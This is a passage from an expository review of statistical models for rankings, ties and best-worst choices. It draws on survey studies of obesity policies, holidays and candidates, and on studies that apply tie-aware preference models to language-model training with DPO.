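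Items that are not in the answer do not affect the sum. With strengths of 5, 3 and 1, suppose we know only that A beats C. The compatible rankings are A, B, C (probability 0.417), A, C, B (0.139) and B, A, C (0.278). Their probabilities add up to 5/6, or about 0.833, which is also the probability the Bradley-Terry model gives using A and C alone. The total would be the same for any strength of B.

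A best-worst choice can be treated in the same way, by adding up the probabilities of all the full rankings that fit it. *Best, worst, and Best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models* models people as having an underlying ranking of all the options when they choose. With three items, this gives the same probability as a model in which people choose the best first and then the worst. With five, "A best, E worst" fits six full rankings, because B, C and D can come in any order. If the strengths run from 5 for A down to 1 for E, the probabilities of these rankings add up to 0.184, compared with 0.160 if people choose the best first, 0.156 if they choose the worst first and 0.171 under maxdiff. Adding them up treats the order of B, C and D as unknown, which is reasonable here because the question didn't ask for it.

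Partial rankings are hard to analyze whole because each one can fit a very large number of full rankings. Khetan and Oh consider people who say which item they put in tenth place and which nine are above it, but not the order of those nine. Each such answer fits at least 362,880 rankings. Breaking the answers into pairs is far faster, but Khetan and Oh's analysis suggests that the squared error could be about ten times as large.

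Yamashita and colleagues reduce the work by building the rankings from the top and reusing partial results. At each step, an item may come next only if no remaining item has to be above it. Its probability of coming next is its strength divided by the total strength of all remaining items, including those that may not come next. Many rankings leave the same set of items at some step, so the program needs to compute the probability of completing the ranking from each set only once. Eight items have 40,320 possible rankings but only 256 subsets. The number of subsets still doubles with each extra item, so the method suits short lists.

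They used this method to train language models on the results of automatic tests. They ranked one response above another if it passed every test the other passed and at least one more, and otherwise left the two unordered. They also trained models on the same comparisons broken into pairs. On a set of short programming problems, their smaller model solved 44.7% with the exact method and 39.7% with pairs. In a test of following several instructions at once, the figures were 61.3% and 61.0%. Although the gain was not always large, there was little reason to avoid the exact method, since it added less than 0.1% to the training time on the programming tasks.

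### When counts are good enough

Under the maxdiff model, utilities can be estimated from simple counts without losing any information. Each answer adds u(best) − u(worst) to the logarithm of the probability of the whole dataset, so in the total, each item's utility is multiplied by the number of times it was chosen as best minus the number of times it was chosen as worst. The only other term depends on the utilities and on which sets the respondents saw, but not on how they answered. Two datasets with the same questions and the same counts therefore lead to the same estimates, even if the individual answers differ. *Models of best-worst choice and ranking among multiattribute options (profiles)* (2011) proves a result of this kind for the maxdiff model.

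An analyst still has to convert the counts into utilities, but sometimes the scores are close enough to use without conversion. With strengths of 5, 3 and 1, the maxdiff model predicts average scores of 0.54, 0.15 and −0.69. The utilities, shifted to average zero, are 0.71, 0.20 and −0.90. Each score is about three quarters of the matching utility, so charts of the two would show the same pattern.

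Flynn and colleagues found something similar in real data. They asked dermatology patients in Britain to pick the best and worst feature of each of 16 imaginary appointments, which varied in waiting time, the doctor's expertise, convenience and thoroughness. Their main analysis covered 55 patients. They first fitted the maxdiff model, then an approximation that treats the best and worst choices as independent. Both put the four attributes in the same order of overall impact, although the gaps between the best and worst levels of each attribute were 13% to 23% smaller in the approximation. They also fitted the approximate model to 20 totals, which counted how often patients picked each feature as best and as worst. The results closely matched those from the individual answers, with an R² of 0.99. The same kind of check on the maxdiff model, using totals for each best-worst pair, gave an R²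 of 0.96.

Scores become misleading when an item is far ahead of the rest. If A's strength rises from 5 to 50, its score goes from 0.54 to 0.95. A further rise to 500 takes the score only to 0.995, although utility increases by the same amount both times. When an item is best every time, its score is 1 and its maximum-likelihood utility is infinite, because raising the utility always improves the fit. Neither value shows how far ahead the item is. More generally, a Plackett-Luce fit has a finite answer only if no group of items always beats all the others.

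Unequal competition is a more serious problem because it can reverse the order. Suppose B, with a strength of 3, appears only with A and C, whose strengths are 5 and 1. D, with a strength of 2, appears only with C and another response of strength 1. Under the maxdiff model, B's average score is 0.15 and D's is 0.43, yet people would prefer B to D 60% of the time. Fitting the model to the answers would put B ahead, because C appears in both sets and so lets the model compare B with D.

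The usual protection is a balanced design, in which every item appears equally often and every pair of items appears together equally often. This is impractical for long lists. *Calculating Aggregate Scores*, a guide to scoring software, gives the example of 150 items and suggests Elo ratings instead. This method, which comes from chess, treats each implied pair as a game. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the loser had the higher rating. With the common setting of 30 points per game, beating an equal opponent earns 15 points and beating one rated 400 points higher earns 27. The results depend on the order of the games, so the software repeats the calculation in several random orders.

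The problem is greatest in very large studies. *Adding volition to word processing* reports how useful people thought it was to know each of 80,000 English words and expressions. Respondents saw six at a time and picked the most and least useful. Each word appeared 18 times, so it could be compared with at most 90 others, and its best-minus-worst count would depend partly on which ones. The study instead used Value Learning, an algorithm that Hollis had found in 2018 to be the best of several scoring methods for such data. Even so, scores based on six appearances per word correlated at only 0.57 between batches. Combining the three batches raised the estimated reliability to 0.80.

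## What does a missing comparison mean?

Most answers leave some pairs of items unordered, and an analyst has to decide what to do with those pairs. Suppose Ana's answers don't show whether she prefers response C or response D. There are five possible reasons.

| Reason | Example | What we learn about C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Never shown together | Ana saw C in one question and D in another | Nothing directly, though other items may link them |
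| The format did not ask | She picked A as best and E as worst of five | Both lie between A and E |
| Indifference | She would be equally happy with either | Their utilities are close |
| Incomparability | C is more helpful, D is safer, and she can't weigh one against the other | Each is better in some way |
| Stopping early | She ranked A and B, then gave up | It depends on why she stopped |

Confusing these reasons leads to errors. In the best-worst example, an analyst might record B, C and D as a three-way tie. That would pull the fitted utilities of B and D closer together, even though Ana would prefer B to D two times in three under the strengths used earlier.

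If a Dublin voter ranked only three of the twelve candidates, the PrefLib file that ties unranked candidates for last place records a nine-way tie. She may have disliked those nine equally, known nothing about them or lost patience, and her ballot would look the same in each case.

### When part of a ranking is hidden

Statisticians call it "coarsening" when a person has a full ranking but the data include only part of it. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) describes a process in which the person first forms a full ranking and a second step then hides some of it. Most methods ignore the second step.

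An analyst can safely ignore why comparisons are missing if every full ranking that fits the recorded answer was equally likely to produce that record. Suppose Ana names A and B as her top two of five, and the analyst records that the other three rank below them. Every ranking that starts with A and B would have produced this record, so the top-m formula gives the right utilities. If the analyst records only "A over B", the condition fails. The ranking C, A, B, D, E also puts A over B, but Ana would then have named C and A, which would have produced a different record.

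Researchers often leave items out deliberately, showing each person a random selection. This is harmless under the Plackett-Luce model, because its formula for the items shown doesn't depend on the rest. Kidwell, Mao and Lebanon (2008) suggest in *Non-Parametric Modeling and Survey Design for Censored Preference Data* that varying the format between respondents may reduce error and effort.

A top-two question hides every position in the ranking below second, whichever items occupy them. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues call this rank-dependent coarsening. In their example, three items have strengths of 14, 5 and 1, and the data show only which item came first and which came second.

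| Pair | True chance that the stronger item wins | Chance in the recorded pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 14 against 5 | 74% | 71% |
| 14 against 1 | 93% | 76% |
| 5 against 1 | 83% | 56% |

The weakest item looks much better than it is because it enters the data only when it reaches the top two. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these pairs would give strengths of about 3.2, 1.3 and 1.

The order is still right. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues prove that if people rank by the Plackett-Luce model, hiding positions never changes which item in a pair wins most of their recorded comparisons. With enough data, an analyst can therefore recover the order by counting how many rivals each item usually beats. The Bradley-Terry model also recovered the order well in simulations, but they have no proof for that model.

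This guarantee can fail for other patterns of preference. Suppose 80% of people rank three items, from best to worst, as A, B, C, while 10% rank them B, C, A and 10% rank them C, B, A. If the data include only second and third place, A appears only when it is ranked last, so it loses every recorded comparison even though 80% of people like it best.

### When popularity looks like quality

The guarantee also fails when some items are more likely to be hidden than others, as happens whenever people rank only the items they know.

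Suppose a survey asks 100 people to rank the restaurants they know. All 100 know the Harbour, which is on the main street, but only 20 know the Garden. Fifteen of those 20 prefer the Garden.

If the analyst puts unranked restaurants last, the Harbour ranks above the Garden on 85 of 100 lists. Eighty of those 85 come from people who have never heard of the Garden, so the result mostly measures how well known the restaurants are.

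The analyst could instead leave the pair unordered on those 80 lists, as Zhao and Xia did for the friend who knew nothing about the fourth restaurant. The Garden then wins 15 to 5. This is a fair estimate if the 20 people who know the Garden are typical, but people tend to try places they expect to like. Suppose only 24 of the other 80 would prefer the Garden if they went. Then 39% of all 100 people would prefer it, compared with 15% under the first method and 75% under the second.

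No formula can recover the 39% from the lists alone. Asking people to mark the restaurants they don't know would separate ignorance from dislike, but the researcher would still need to send a random sample of the 80 to the Garden.

### How to model ties

Many people express indifference between some options if the question lets them. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, showed 138 people 50 menus of gift cards and let them choose as many options as they liked from each. Anyone who chose a whole menu might receive a random item from it, so choosing everything made sense only if all the items seemed equally good. The choices of 100 participants nearly followed a consistent order, and 83% of those orders contained at least one tie.

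Forcing people to break ties can change a group's decision. In Gerasimou's example, Anna wants her community to plant trees rather than build a playground, while Basel and Cora don't mind which it does. If each of them must pick one and both pick the playground, it wins by two votes to one even though nobody prefers it. If Basel and Cora choose at random, this happens a quarter of the time.

Two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model give ties a probability of their own. Rao and Kupper proposed the first in 1967. They assumed that a judge cannot notice a difference below some threshold and then declares a tie:

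P(A over B) = s(A) / [s(A) + ν × s(B)]

The number ν is at least 1, and a higher value means more ties. In 1970 Davidson instead made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

P(A over B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B) + 2κ × √(s(A) × s(B))]

In both models, a tie takes whatever probability is left after the two possible wins. With ν = 3 or κ = 1, equally strong items tie half the time. For A and E, with strengths of 5 and 1, the models then predict:

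| Model | A preferred | Tie | E preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 83% | Not allowed | 17% |
| Rao-Kupper | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| Davidson | 48% | 43% | 10% |

The model determines whether an analyst can safely discard ties. Under Davidson's model, A still wins five times as often as E, so discarding the ties wastes data but doesn't bias the result. Under Rao and Kupper's model, A wins ten times as often as E, so an analyst who dropped the ties and fitted the Bradley-Terry model would overestimate A's strength relative to E by a factor of two.

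### What ties add to AI training

AI developers often discard close pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that the developers of Llama 3 left out pairs of similar responses when they applied DPO. Discarding close pairs can remove a lot of data. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, found that ties made up 29.4% of the human judgments in a dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

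Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with each of the two tie models. For a clear preference, training still pushes the scores of the two responses apart, but for a tie it pulls them together. To test this on translation, they had a language model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the results automatically. They treated the best and worst translations as a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores as a tie.

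Adding the ties to ordinary DPO's training data made the translations worse. The new versions also used the ties, but they performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on clear preferences and changed the original model less.

They were also better at recognizing ties. On new pairs, half of them ties, the Rao-Kupper version correctly classified 73.1% as a tie or a clear preference. Ordinary DPO trained without ties correctly classified 60.1% under the same rule and recognized only a third of the ties. It often scored one of two nearly equal translations far higher than the other. Chen and colleagues (2025) later reported that the tie models also outperformed DPO in translation and mathematics.

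Guo and colleagues developed TODO, a method that puts a version of the Rao-Kupper model into DPO. They trained two language models on sets of 20,000 pairs with different shares of ties, then scored the models on MT Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten.

| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
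| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

Mistral's largest gain from TODO over DPO came when the data contained no ties, although Guo and colleagues credit much of TODO's success to its handling of ties. The gain probably came from TODO's requirement that the preferred response beat the other by a margin, which changes how it learns from clear preferences. More ties lowered Mistral's score under both methods, but Llama 3 did benefit from ties when they made up 20% of the data.

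The results are slightly more encouraging when people declared the ties themselves. On the Chatbot Arena data, including ties raised TODO's accuracy in predicting preferences from 76.8% to 78.5%, while DPO was most accurate without them, at 77.5%. A tie model therefore seems to prevent the harm that ties do to ordinary DPO, but the evidence that ties improve the final system is weak.

Some of the ties in these experiments may not have been real ties. In slides on the tie models, Chen describes another translation test, which counted a pair as tied if different measures of quality ranked the two translations in different orders. One translation might be more accurate and the other more fluent without the two being equally good.

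### When people cannot compare two things

A small improvement can help distinguish incomparability from indifference. If Ana is indifferent between two responses, correcting a typo in one should be enough to make her prefer it. If one response is more helpful and the other is safer, and she can't weigh helpfulness against safety, correcting the typo probably won't be enough.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, propose letting people answer that the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equal, or the two are incomparable. Developers usually discard a pair if the labeller can't choose. Drago and colleagues argue that an answer of "incomparable" is useful because it shows where two objectives conflict.

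In their model, each item has a separate utility for each objective, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. Each of the four answers gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

- First better: half the sum of the differences in utility
- Second better: minus half that sum
- Equal: a constant, α
- Incomparable: β + γ × the spread of the differences

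The spread is √d times their standard deviation, where d is the number of objectives. It is large when the first item is far ahead on one objective and far behind on another. If we set α to 0.5, β to 0 and γ to 0.5, the model predicts:

| First item's lead in speed | First item's lead in safety | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
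| +3 | −3 | 8% | 8% | 14% | 70% |
| +3 | +3 | 88% | 0% | 7% | 4% |

With only two answers allowed, the first two rows would look identical. In both cases the first item would win half the time, whether the cars were equally good or one was fast and the other safe. If the researcher repeated the question, the labeller would contradict herself about half the time, and the analyst would put this down to careless answers. (Among many labellers, an even split could also mean that half of them firmly prefer each item.)

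People seem to be more consistent when they can decline to choose. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose from every possible menu of two or more out of five headsets. One group had to choose each time, while the other could postpone the choice at the risk of a small charge. The paper's supplement reports that 56% of the forced group and 72% of the other group never contradicted themselves by choosing one headset over another in one menu and doing the reverse in a different menu. Part of the gap may arise because people who postpone make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves.

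Offering more answers doesn't solve the problem if people can still choose the same one for different reasons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants could say that one response was "much better" or "slightly better", or that the two were about the same. When ten of them repeated their judgments three days later, they preferred the same response in 73.9% of the "much better" cases and 58.6% of the "slightly better" ones. The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" cases. But people might choose "slightly better" either because the two responses are similar or because each has a large advantage over the other, and this scale can't distinguish these cases.

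*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) uses separate labels for "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge". This distinguishes two good answers from two bad ones, but the second label can still mean either that both answers were judged wrong or that they could not be judged.

Drago and colleagues' model has a similar weakness. They acknowledge that people may also call two things incomparable because the request is unclear or information is missing, but the model attributes every such answer to conflicting objectives. It also requires the number of objectives to be specified in advance. With two, it can recover the utilities except for which objective is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities fit the same answers equally well.

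## Do best, worst and middle choices express the same preferences?

When an analyst fits one model to a whole ranking, the model treats every position as evidence about the same utilities. Statisticians call this pooling, and it makes a ranking or a best-worst choice more informative than a single best choice. But Ana might pick her favourite response because it is helpful overall and her least favourite because it contains a factual error. A single set of utilities would then describe both choices poorly.

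### Noise and trade-offs

People's later choices can differ from their first ones because the later choices are noisier, or because people weigh the options' features differently. Suppose people choose among policies that would reduce obesity and raise taxes. An analyst estimates the utility of one percentage point less obesity and of one dollar more tax. The ratio of the two is how much people would pay for each percentage point.

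| Choices | Utility of one point less obesity | Utility of one dollar more tax | Would pay per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 0.6 | −0.10 | $6 |
| Later choices, noisier | 0.3 | −0.05 | $6 |
| Later choices, different trade-off | 0.4 | −0.05 | $8 |

Estimated utilities measure preferences relative to random error, so doubling the error halves every estimate. If one policy cuts obesity by two points more than another at the same cost, people choose it 77% of the time in the first row and 65% in the second. People in the second row choose less consistently but would still pay $6. Economists call the multiplier shared by all the utilities the scale, which is 1 in the first row and 0.5 in the second. The third row has a different trade-off, so no multiplier can turn the first row into it.

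In *Testing the stability of utility parameters*, Giergiczny, Dekker and colleagues (2017) test whether these choices express the same preferences by fitting several models to the same answers. One model gives all choices the same utilities and the same scale. Another keeps the utilities the same but lets the scale differ between first, second and later choices. A third has separate utilities for each of these choices. The models with more free parameters always fit at least as well, so the analyst checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

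The usual measure of improvement in fit is twice the gain in log-likelihood. In one of Giergiczny and colleagues' datasets, the model with separate utilities had 38 more parameters than the model with separate scales. Chance alone would typically improve the fit by about 38 on this measure, and the actual improvement was 692. Because large samples can reveal trivial differences, they also used a stricter criterion that subtracts a penalty for each extra parameter. The penalties totalled 401, so the model with separate utilities was still clearly better.

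### Are lower ranks less reliable?

Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, analysed rankings of eight options for mobile phones. As they added lower ranks, the estimated utilities shrank towards zero, which is what would happen if people ranked their less preferred options more carelessly. Hausman and Ruud proposed a model with a different scale for different ranks. Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi (1991) had to reject a model that combined all the ranks in their data, even with a separate scale for each rank.

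Utilities estimated from full rankings can be smaller than those estimated from best choices alone, even when people rank perfectly coherently. Yan and Yoo (2014) show in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* that a wrong assumption about random errors can produce this difference, which is commonly attributed to the fatigue of ranking many options. In one of their examples, three items have utilities of 2.22, 1.11 and 0, and the random errors follow a normal distribution instead of the Gumbel distribution that the Plackett-Luce model assumes. With a very large sample, the model estimates the first two utilities at 2.33 and 1.30 from best choices alone, but at 1.97 and 0.95 from full rankings.

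The estimates shrink even though no one has become less careful. They also shrink by different proportions, so a change of scale can't fully explain the gap. A failed pooling test may therefore mean only that the analyst assumed the wrong shape for the errors. Nair, Bhat and colleagues propose probit-based models, which use normal errors, as an alternative for rankings. Another approach is to ask different groups different questions about the same choice sets and fit the same model to each group's answers. If the question made no difference, the groups would produce similar rankings and similar estimates, even if the model were wrong.

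### An experiment with Australian taxpayers

Huls, Lancsar and colleagues (2022), in *Two for the price of one*, ran such an experiment with 2,935 taxpayers from an online panel. Each person answered 16 questions about policies to reduce obesity, such as a tax on sugary drinks or a ban on advertising unhealthy food to children. Each question showed two policies and the option of doing nothing new. The policies differed in type, the share of Australians who would be obese in 2020 (28% to 32%) and the extra tax the respondent would pay ($12 to $480 a year).

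Huls and colleagues randomly assigned people to three groups. In the best-worst group, 997 people chose the best option and then the worst of the other two. In the best-best group, 926 people chose the best and then the better of the other two. The remaining 1,012 people numbered all three options in order. Every format gave a full ranking of the three options, so the researchers could apply the same exploded logit model to all three groups.

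| Choice | Would pay per percentage point | Scale | Found it easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-worst: best | $5.77 | 1 (reference) | 63% |
| Best-worst: worst of the other two | $7.71 | 0.39 | 59% |
| Best-best: best | $5.72 | 0.73 | 62% |
| Best-best: second best | $6.69 | 0.73 | 49% |
| Ranking: first place | $5.44 | 0.69 | 69% (whole task) |
| Ranking: second place | $6.40 | 0.61 | 69% (whole task) |

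In all three groups, second choices implied a higher payment for each percentage point of obesity reduction, but these gaps are weak evidence by themselves. The largest, $1.94 in the best-worst group, is only about two standard errors if we treat the two estimates as independent, and the others are little more than one.

Testing all the utilities together, including those for the types of policy, gives stronger evidence. Estimating separate utilities for first and second choices required 34 more parameters in each group and improved fit by 860 in the best-worst group, 508 in the best-best group and 187 in the ranking group. Huls and colleagues therefore rejected pooling first and second choices in every group, although the mismatch was much smaller for rankings.

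Once someone has removed the best of three options, choosing the worse of the remaining two is logically the same decision as choosing the better one, and the model gives both the same probability. Yet the scale was 0.39 in the best-worst group, which was asked for the worst option, and 0.73 in the best-best group, which was asked for the second best. Assuming the wrong error distribution could not produce this difference, so the likely cause is the wording or the switch from choosing to rejecting.

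Some of the extra noise may have arisen because respondents were unfamiliar with the task. The scale of the worst choices rose by about 3% with each question, which would take it from 0.39 at the start to about 0.64 by the sixteenth.

This much noise removes most of the benefit of the second question. If all choices were equally noisy, the second question would raise the value of an answer from about 1.3 paired comparisons to 2.3. But information is proportional to the square of the scale, so a second choice with a scale of 0.39 provides only 15% of the information it otherwise would. The best-worst answer is then worth about 1.5 paired comparisons, even if both choices reflect the same trade-offs.

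In the best-worst group, pooling both choices actually raised the standard error of the payment per percentage point, from $0.47 with best choices alone to $0.69. Discarding about half the group would have lost as much precision. The standard error rose slightly in the ranking group, from $0.48 to $0.51, and fell only in the best-best group, from $0.59 to $0.49. Huls and colleagues conclude that all three formats are more efficient than first choices alone, but for this trade-off only best-best was.

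They prefer ranking and best-best to best-worst mainly because the worst choices were the noisiest and the least consistent with the first choices. Best-best gave the most precise pooled estimates. Ranking was the easiest, and people who had done it were the least likely to want another format. Of the ranking group, 27% would have preferred best-worst, while 41% of the best-worst group would have preferred ranking.

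However, their first recommendation is to ask only for the best option in most studies. They would use ranking or best-best when the budget is tight or few participants are available. They didn't include a group that made only best choices, so the experiment can't show whether a second question changes the first answer. It also can't show how the formats compare when lists are longer, where ranking might be harder.

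### Is the worst choice the opposite of the best?

Hawkins, Marley and colleagues (2014), in *The best of times and the worst of times are interchangeable*, reached a more favourable conclusion about worst choices. Participants chose the best option, the worst option or both. One experiment asked them to judge areas and another to compare mobile phones with different features. In both, the options people often chose as best were ones they rarely chose as worst. Adding the second question did not change the preferences people expressed in the first. A model of choices and response times also worked well when it treated best and worst as opposite ends of one dimension.

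Krucien and colleagues tried the same three tasks in health care in 2019. Huls and colleagues report that the study found different trade-offs across the tasks, even after allowing for scale. The participants had chronic pain and chose among programmes to help them manage it; 156 made only best choices, 155 only worst choices and 517 both. The best choices implied that people would pay about £16 for better-personalized information, while the worst choices implied about £9 and were also noisier.

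Krucien and colleagues also found that asking for the worst option made the best choices less consistent. They estimated that 36% of people considered every feature when choosing only the best option, compared with 1% when choosing both the best and the worst. Most of the others seemed to ignore cost. This effect is much larger than one would expect from one extra question. It should be treated with caution because the researchers recruited the group that made both choices four months before the other participants, and their model can't easily distinguish people who ignore cost from people who care little about it.

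Dyachenko, Reczek and Allenby (2014), in *Models of Sequential Evaluation in Best-Worst Choice Tasks*, also reject a single process for best and worst answers, but they find the opposite pattern of noise. In a national American survey about hair-care concerns, people were surer about what they liked least than about what they liked most. The model suggests that people tend to identify the worst option first and then the best. In the model, whichever choice comes later also has larger utilities, and so less noise.

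Giergiczny and colleagues had three datasets, and the results were mixed. In the largest, 822 students in Warsaw ranked sets of four holidays. They sometimes picked the best repeatedly and sometimes alternated between best and worst. The two formats produced very similar rankings overall, with 94% agreement on first places and 86% on complete orders. (The students saw different choice sets in the two formats, so these figures compare totals for the whole group and don't show that each student was consistent.)

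The holiday data also cast doubt on one argument for best-worst questions, that worst choices are easier than second-best choices. Relative to first choices, the scale was 1.02 when people next chose the worst option but only 0.83 when they next chose the second best. Other researchers had taken this pattern as evidence that worst choices are easier. But when Giergiczny and colleagues reanalysed the rankings from the second-best format as if people had chosen the best and then the worst, the scale rose to 1.00. The answers were the same, so most of the apparent advantage came from the formula.

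Even so, one set of utilities did not fit all the choices in either format. The first choices differed most from the rest. With the stricter criterion, Giergiczny and colleagues could combine the worst choices with the choices between the last two holidays, but not with the first choices. In the format with only best choices, first choices implied a significantly higher willingness to pay than second choices for eight of the 16 holiday features. Pooling the choices had a smaller effect. In each format, the pooled estimate of willingness to pay differed significantly from the first-choice estimate for four of the 16 features.

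The other two datasets came from British commuters, who picked the best and worst of three options on one screen. Among 916 rail passengers, the best and worst choices differed so much that the estimated values of Wi-Fi and one aspect of the ticket changed sign between them. Among 391 people choosing public transport routes, the stricter criterion supported a single set of utilities, though people gave more weight to average delay when choosing the best route, and more weight to crowding and how often delays occurred when choosing the worst.

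### Why the studies disagree

The kind of item probably explains part of the disagreement. When people compare areas, the smallest is the opposite of the largest by definition. People comparing policies or train services must combine several features, and they may combine them differently when they choose than when they reject. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Hawkins and colleagues found that worst choices were the reverse of best choices even for mobile phones, which also have several features.

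The studies also use different standards for whether best and worst choices agree. A policy that people often choose as best can be one they rarely choose as worst, even if their best choices imply that reducing obesity by one percentage point is worth $5.77 and their worst choices imply $7.71. Best and worst choices can therefore be roughly opposite, as Hawkins and colleagues found, and still fail a test for equal trade-offs. Someone who only needs to know which policies are popular could accept the difference, but someone setting the level of a tax might not.

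The order of questions matters too, but the evidence on it is inconsistent. Dyachenko and colleagues believe that later choices are less noisy, which would give them a higher scale, but the second choices in the Australian experiment did not have a higher scale than the first. When Giergiczny and colleagues let their students decide how to build a ranking, the students repeatedly picked the best remaining holiday in 73% of choice sets and alternated between best and worst in only 11%. This seems to contradict the idea that people start with the worst, although the students may have noticed the worst holiday before they clicked on the best.

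People may also follow a different rule when choosing the worst option than when choosing the best. In the models described so far, a strength can always make up for a weakness, so a large enough fall in obesity would compensate for any tax. Someone choosing the worst policy might instead reject any policy that costs more than $400, whatever its benefits. *Combining data gathering efficiency with behaviourally realistic modelling*, a study of park-and-ride facilities, found signs of this, as good features made up for bad ones less in people's worst choices than in their best choices. An analyst who assumed that people add up the features would mistake such a rule for noise or for a heavier weight on cost.

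When people's preferences differ, their best and worst choices can seem contradictory as a group even if each person is consistent. Wright, Gibson and colleagues (2017), in *What are colorectal cancer survivors' preferences for dietary advice?*, asked 179 people to choose the best and worst of four ways to receive advice. People were more likely to choose an option as best, and also as worst, if it offered the advice in a hospital. The researchers infer that some people wanted to go to a hospital and others wanted to avoid it. When they pooled the answers, the estimated value of a hospital was close to zero, which hid the strong preferences on both sides.

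This can't account for all the failed tests. Huls and colleagues used models in which utilities vary from person to person and still rejected pooling. Giergiczny and colleagues also tried such models on the holiday data and got the same result.

### What an analyst can do

The safest start is to estimate utilities separately for first choices and for each later choice. If these sets of utilities differ only by a common multiplier, the analyst can pool the answers and give each type of choice its own scale. This keeps the information from later choices while giving less weight to the noisier answers. Using one scale for all the answers would understate the differences between items.

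If the trade-offs differ as well, separate scales won't solve the problem. The analyst can then check whether pooling changes the conclusion that matters, such as which policy ranks first or how much people would pay for it. In the data on public transport routes, at most one of the five payment estimates changed significantly. Pooling might be acceptable there, even though the likelihood-ratio test rejected it.

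If lower ranks express different preferences from first choices, an analyst who wants to predict what people will choose should use only the first choices, even though this leaves less data. Asking for the worst option may also change which option people pick as best, and dropping the worst choices afterwards would not undo that. Hawkins and colleagues found that the extra question did no harm, while Krucien and colleagues found that it did. If only first choices matter, it is therefore better to ask only for those from the start.

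Whether best or worst choices matter more depends on the purpose. A health service that wants many people to use a programme needs to know what they would pick, but a government trying to avoid a policy that people would resent may learn more from their worst choices. If best and worst choices imply different trade-offs, an estimate that pools them is a compromise that may suit neither purpose.

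## Which format is most reliable for the time it takes?

A format that reveals a lot in theory is of little use if people would answer differently tomorrow, and longer questions take more time. Studies that directly compare formats measure reliability in different ways. Some repeat questions to the same people and count how often their answers change. Others split the answers into random halves and check whether both give the same result, or compare the margins of error around the estimates. These measures can lead to different conclusions, because the average across many people can be stable even when each person's answers are erratic.

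### Ranking candidates or choosing between two

In *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026) compared rankings with paired choices in two online experiments. In a conjoint experiment, the researcher gives each option randomly chosen features and estimates how much each feature changes the chance that people prefer the option. Most questions were about imaginary candidates for the US House of Representatives, who differed in age, race, gender, career, political experience and party. The researchers broke each ranking into the pairs it implied and calculated standard errors that allow for correlation between one person's answers, so these pairs did not count as independent evidence.

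The first experiment asked 2,211 people about candidates and federal budgets. On each topic, one group made six paired choices and the other ranked three options four times, so everyone saw 12 options. Ranking reduced the standard errors by 12% for candidates and 13% for budgets. Robinson and colleagues compared these reductions with a theoretical prediction of 33%, which applies when both groups answer the same number of questions. When both groups see the same number of options, as they did here, the formula gives 18%, much closer to the results.

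Ranking also took 40% longer for the candidates and about twice as long for the budgets. This more than cancelled the gain, so paired choices gave more precision per minute on both topics.

The second experiment gave the opposite result. Robinson and colleagues randomly assigned 2,837 people to choose between two candidates, rank four or rank six. Everyone answered four questions. Standard errors were 42% smaller with rankings of four than with paired choices, and 55% smaller with rankings of six. Precision depends on the square of the standard error, so we can work out how many paired choices each ranking was worth and compare that with the time it took.

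| Question | Worth, in paired choices | Time, in paired choices |
|---|---|---|
| Rank three candidates (first experiment) | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Rank three budgets (first experiment) | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Rank four candidates (second experiment) | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Rank six candidates (second experiment) | 4.9 | 2.9 |

A ranking of four candidates was worth three paired choices and took as long as two, so it gave about 50% more precision per minute. For six candidates, the gain was about 70%. Robinson and colleagues report lower figures, of 32% and 42%, but these seem to be the time saved for a given level of precision. (Someone who does a job in two thirds of the time gets 50% more done per minute.)

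The rankings were worth less than the theoretical values calculated earlier, which were 2.3 paired comparisons for a ranking of three items and 3.8 for a ranking of four. Some shortfall is to be expected, because that calculation assumed that everyone has the same utilities and ranks carefully to the end.

It is less clear why ranking saved time in the second experiment but not in the first. A paired choice between candidates took 18 seconds in the first experiment and 53 in the second, probably because people in the second also rated each candidate from 0 to 100. An ordinary survey would not ask for these ratings, and the gain per minute might be different without them.

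The additional precision came from the number of comparisons, not their quality. Robinson and colleagues trained a model on each group's answers to predict whether people would vote for a new candidate. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model scored a randomly chosen "yes" higher than a randomly chosen "no", so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy was 0.70 for paired choices and 0.78 for rankings of six. When they kept only four random pairs per person from the rankings, to match the paired group, it fell to 0.71.

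### Showing the same pair again

After the main questions in the second experiment, Robinson and colleagues tested whether people's answers were consistent. They asked each person to choose between two candidates she had already compared. In a separate test, they asked her to rank two other candidates from the earlier questions along with a new one. If the independence of irrelevant alternatives holds, adding the new candidate should not change the order of the other two.

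| Main task | Contradicted when the pair returned alone | Contradicted when the pair returned with a third candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Paired choices | 13% | 19% |
| Rankings of four | 22% | 22% |
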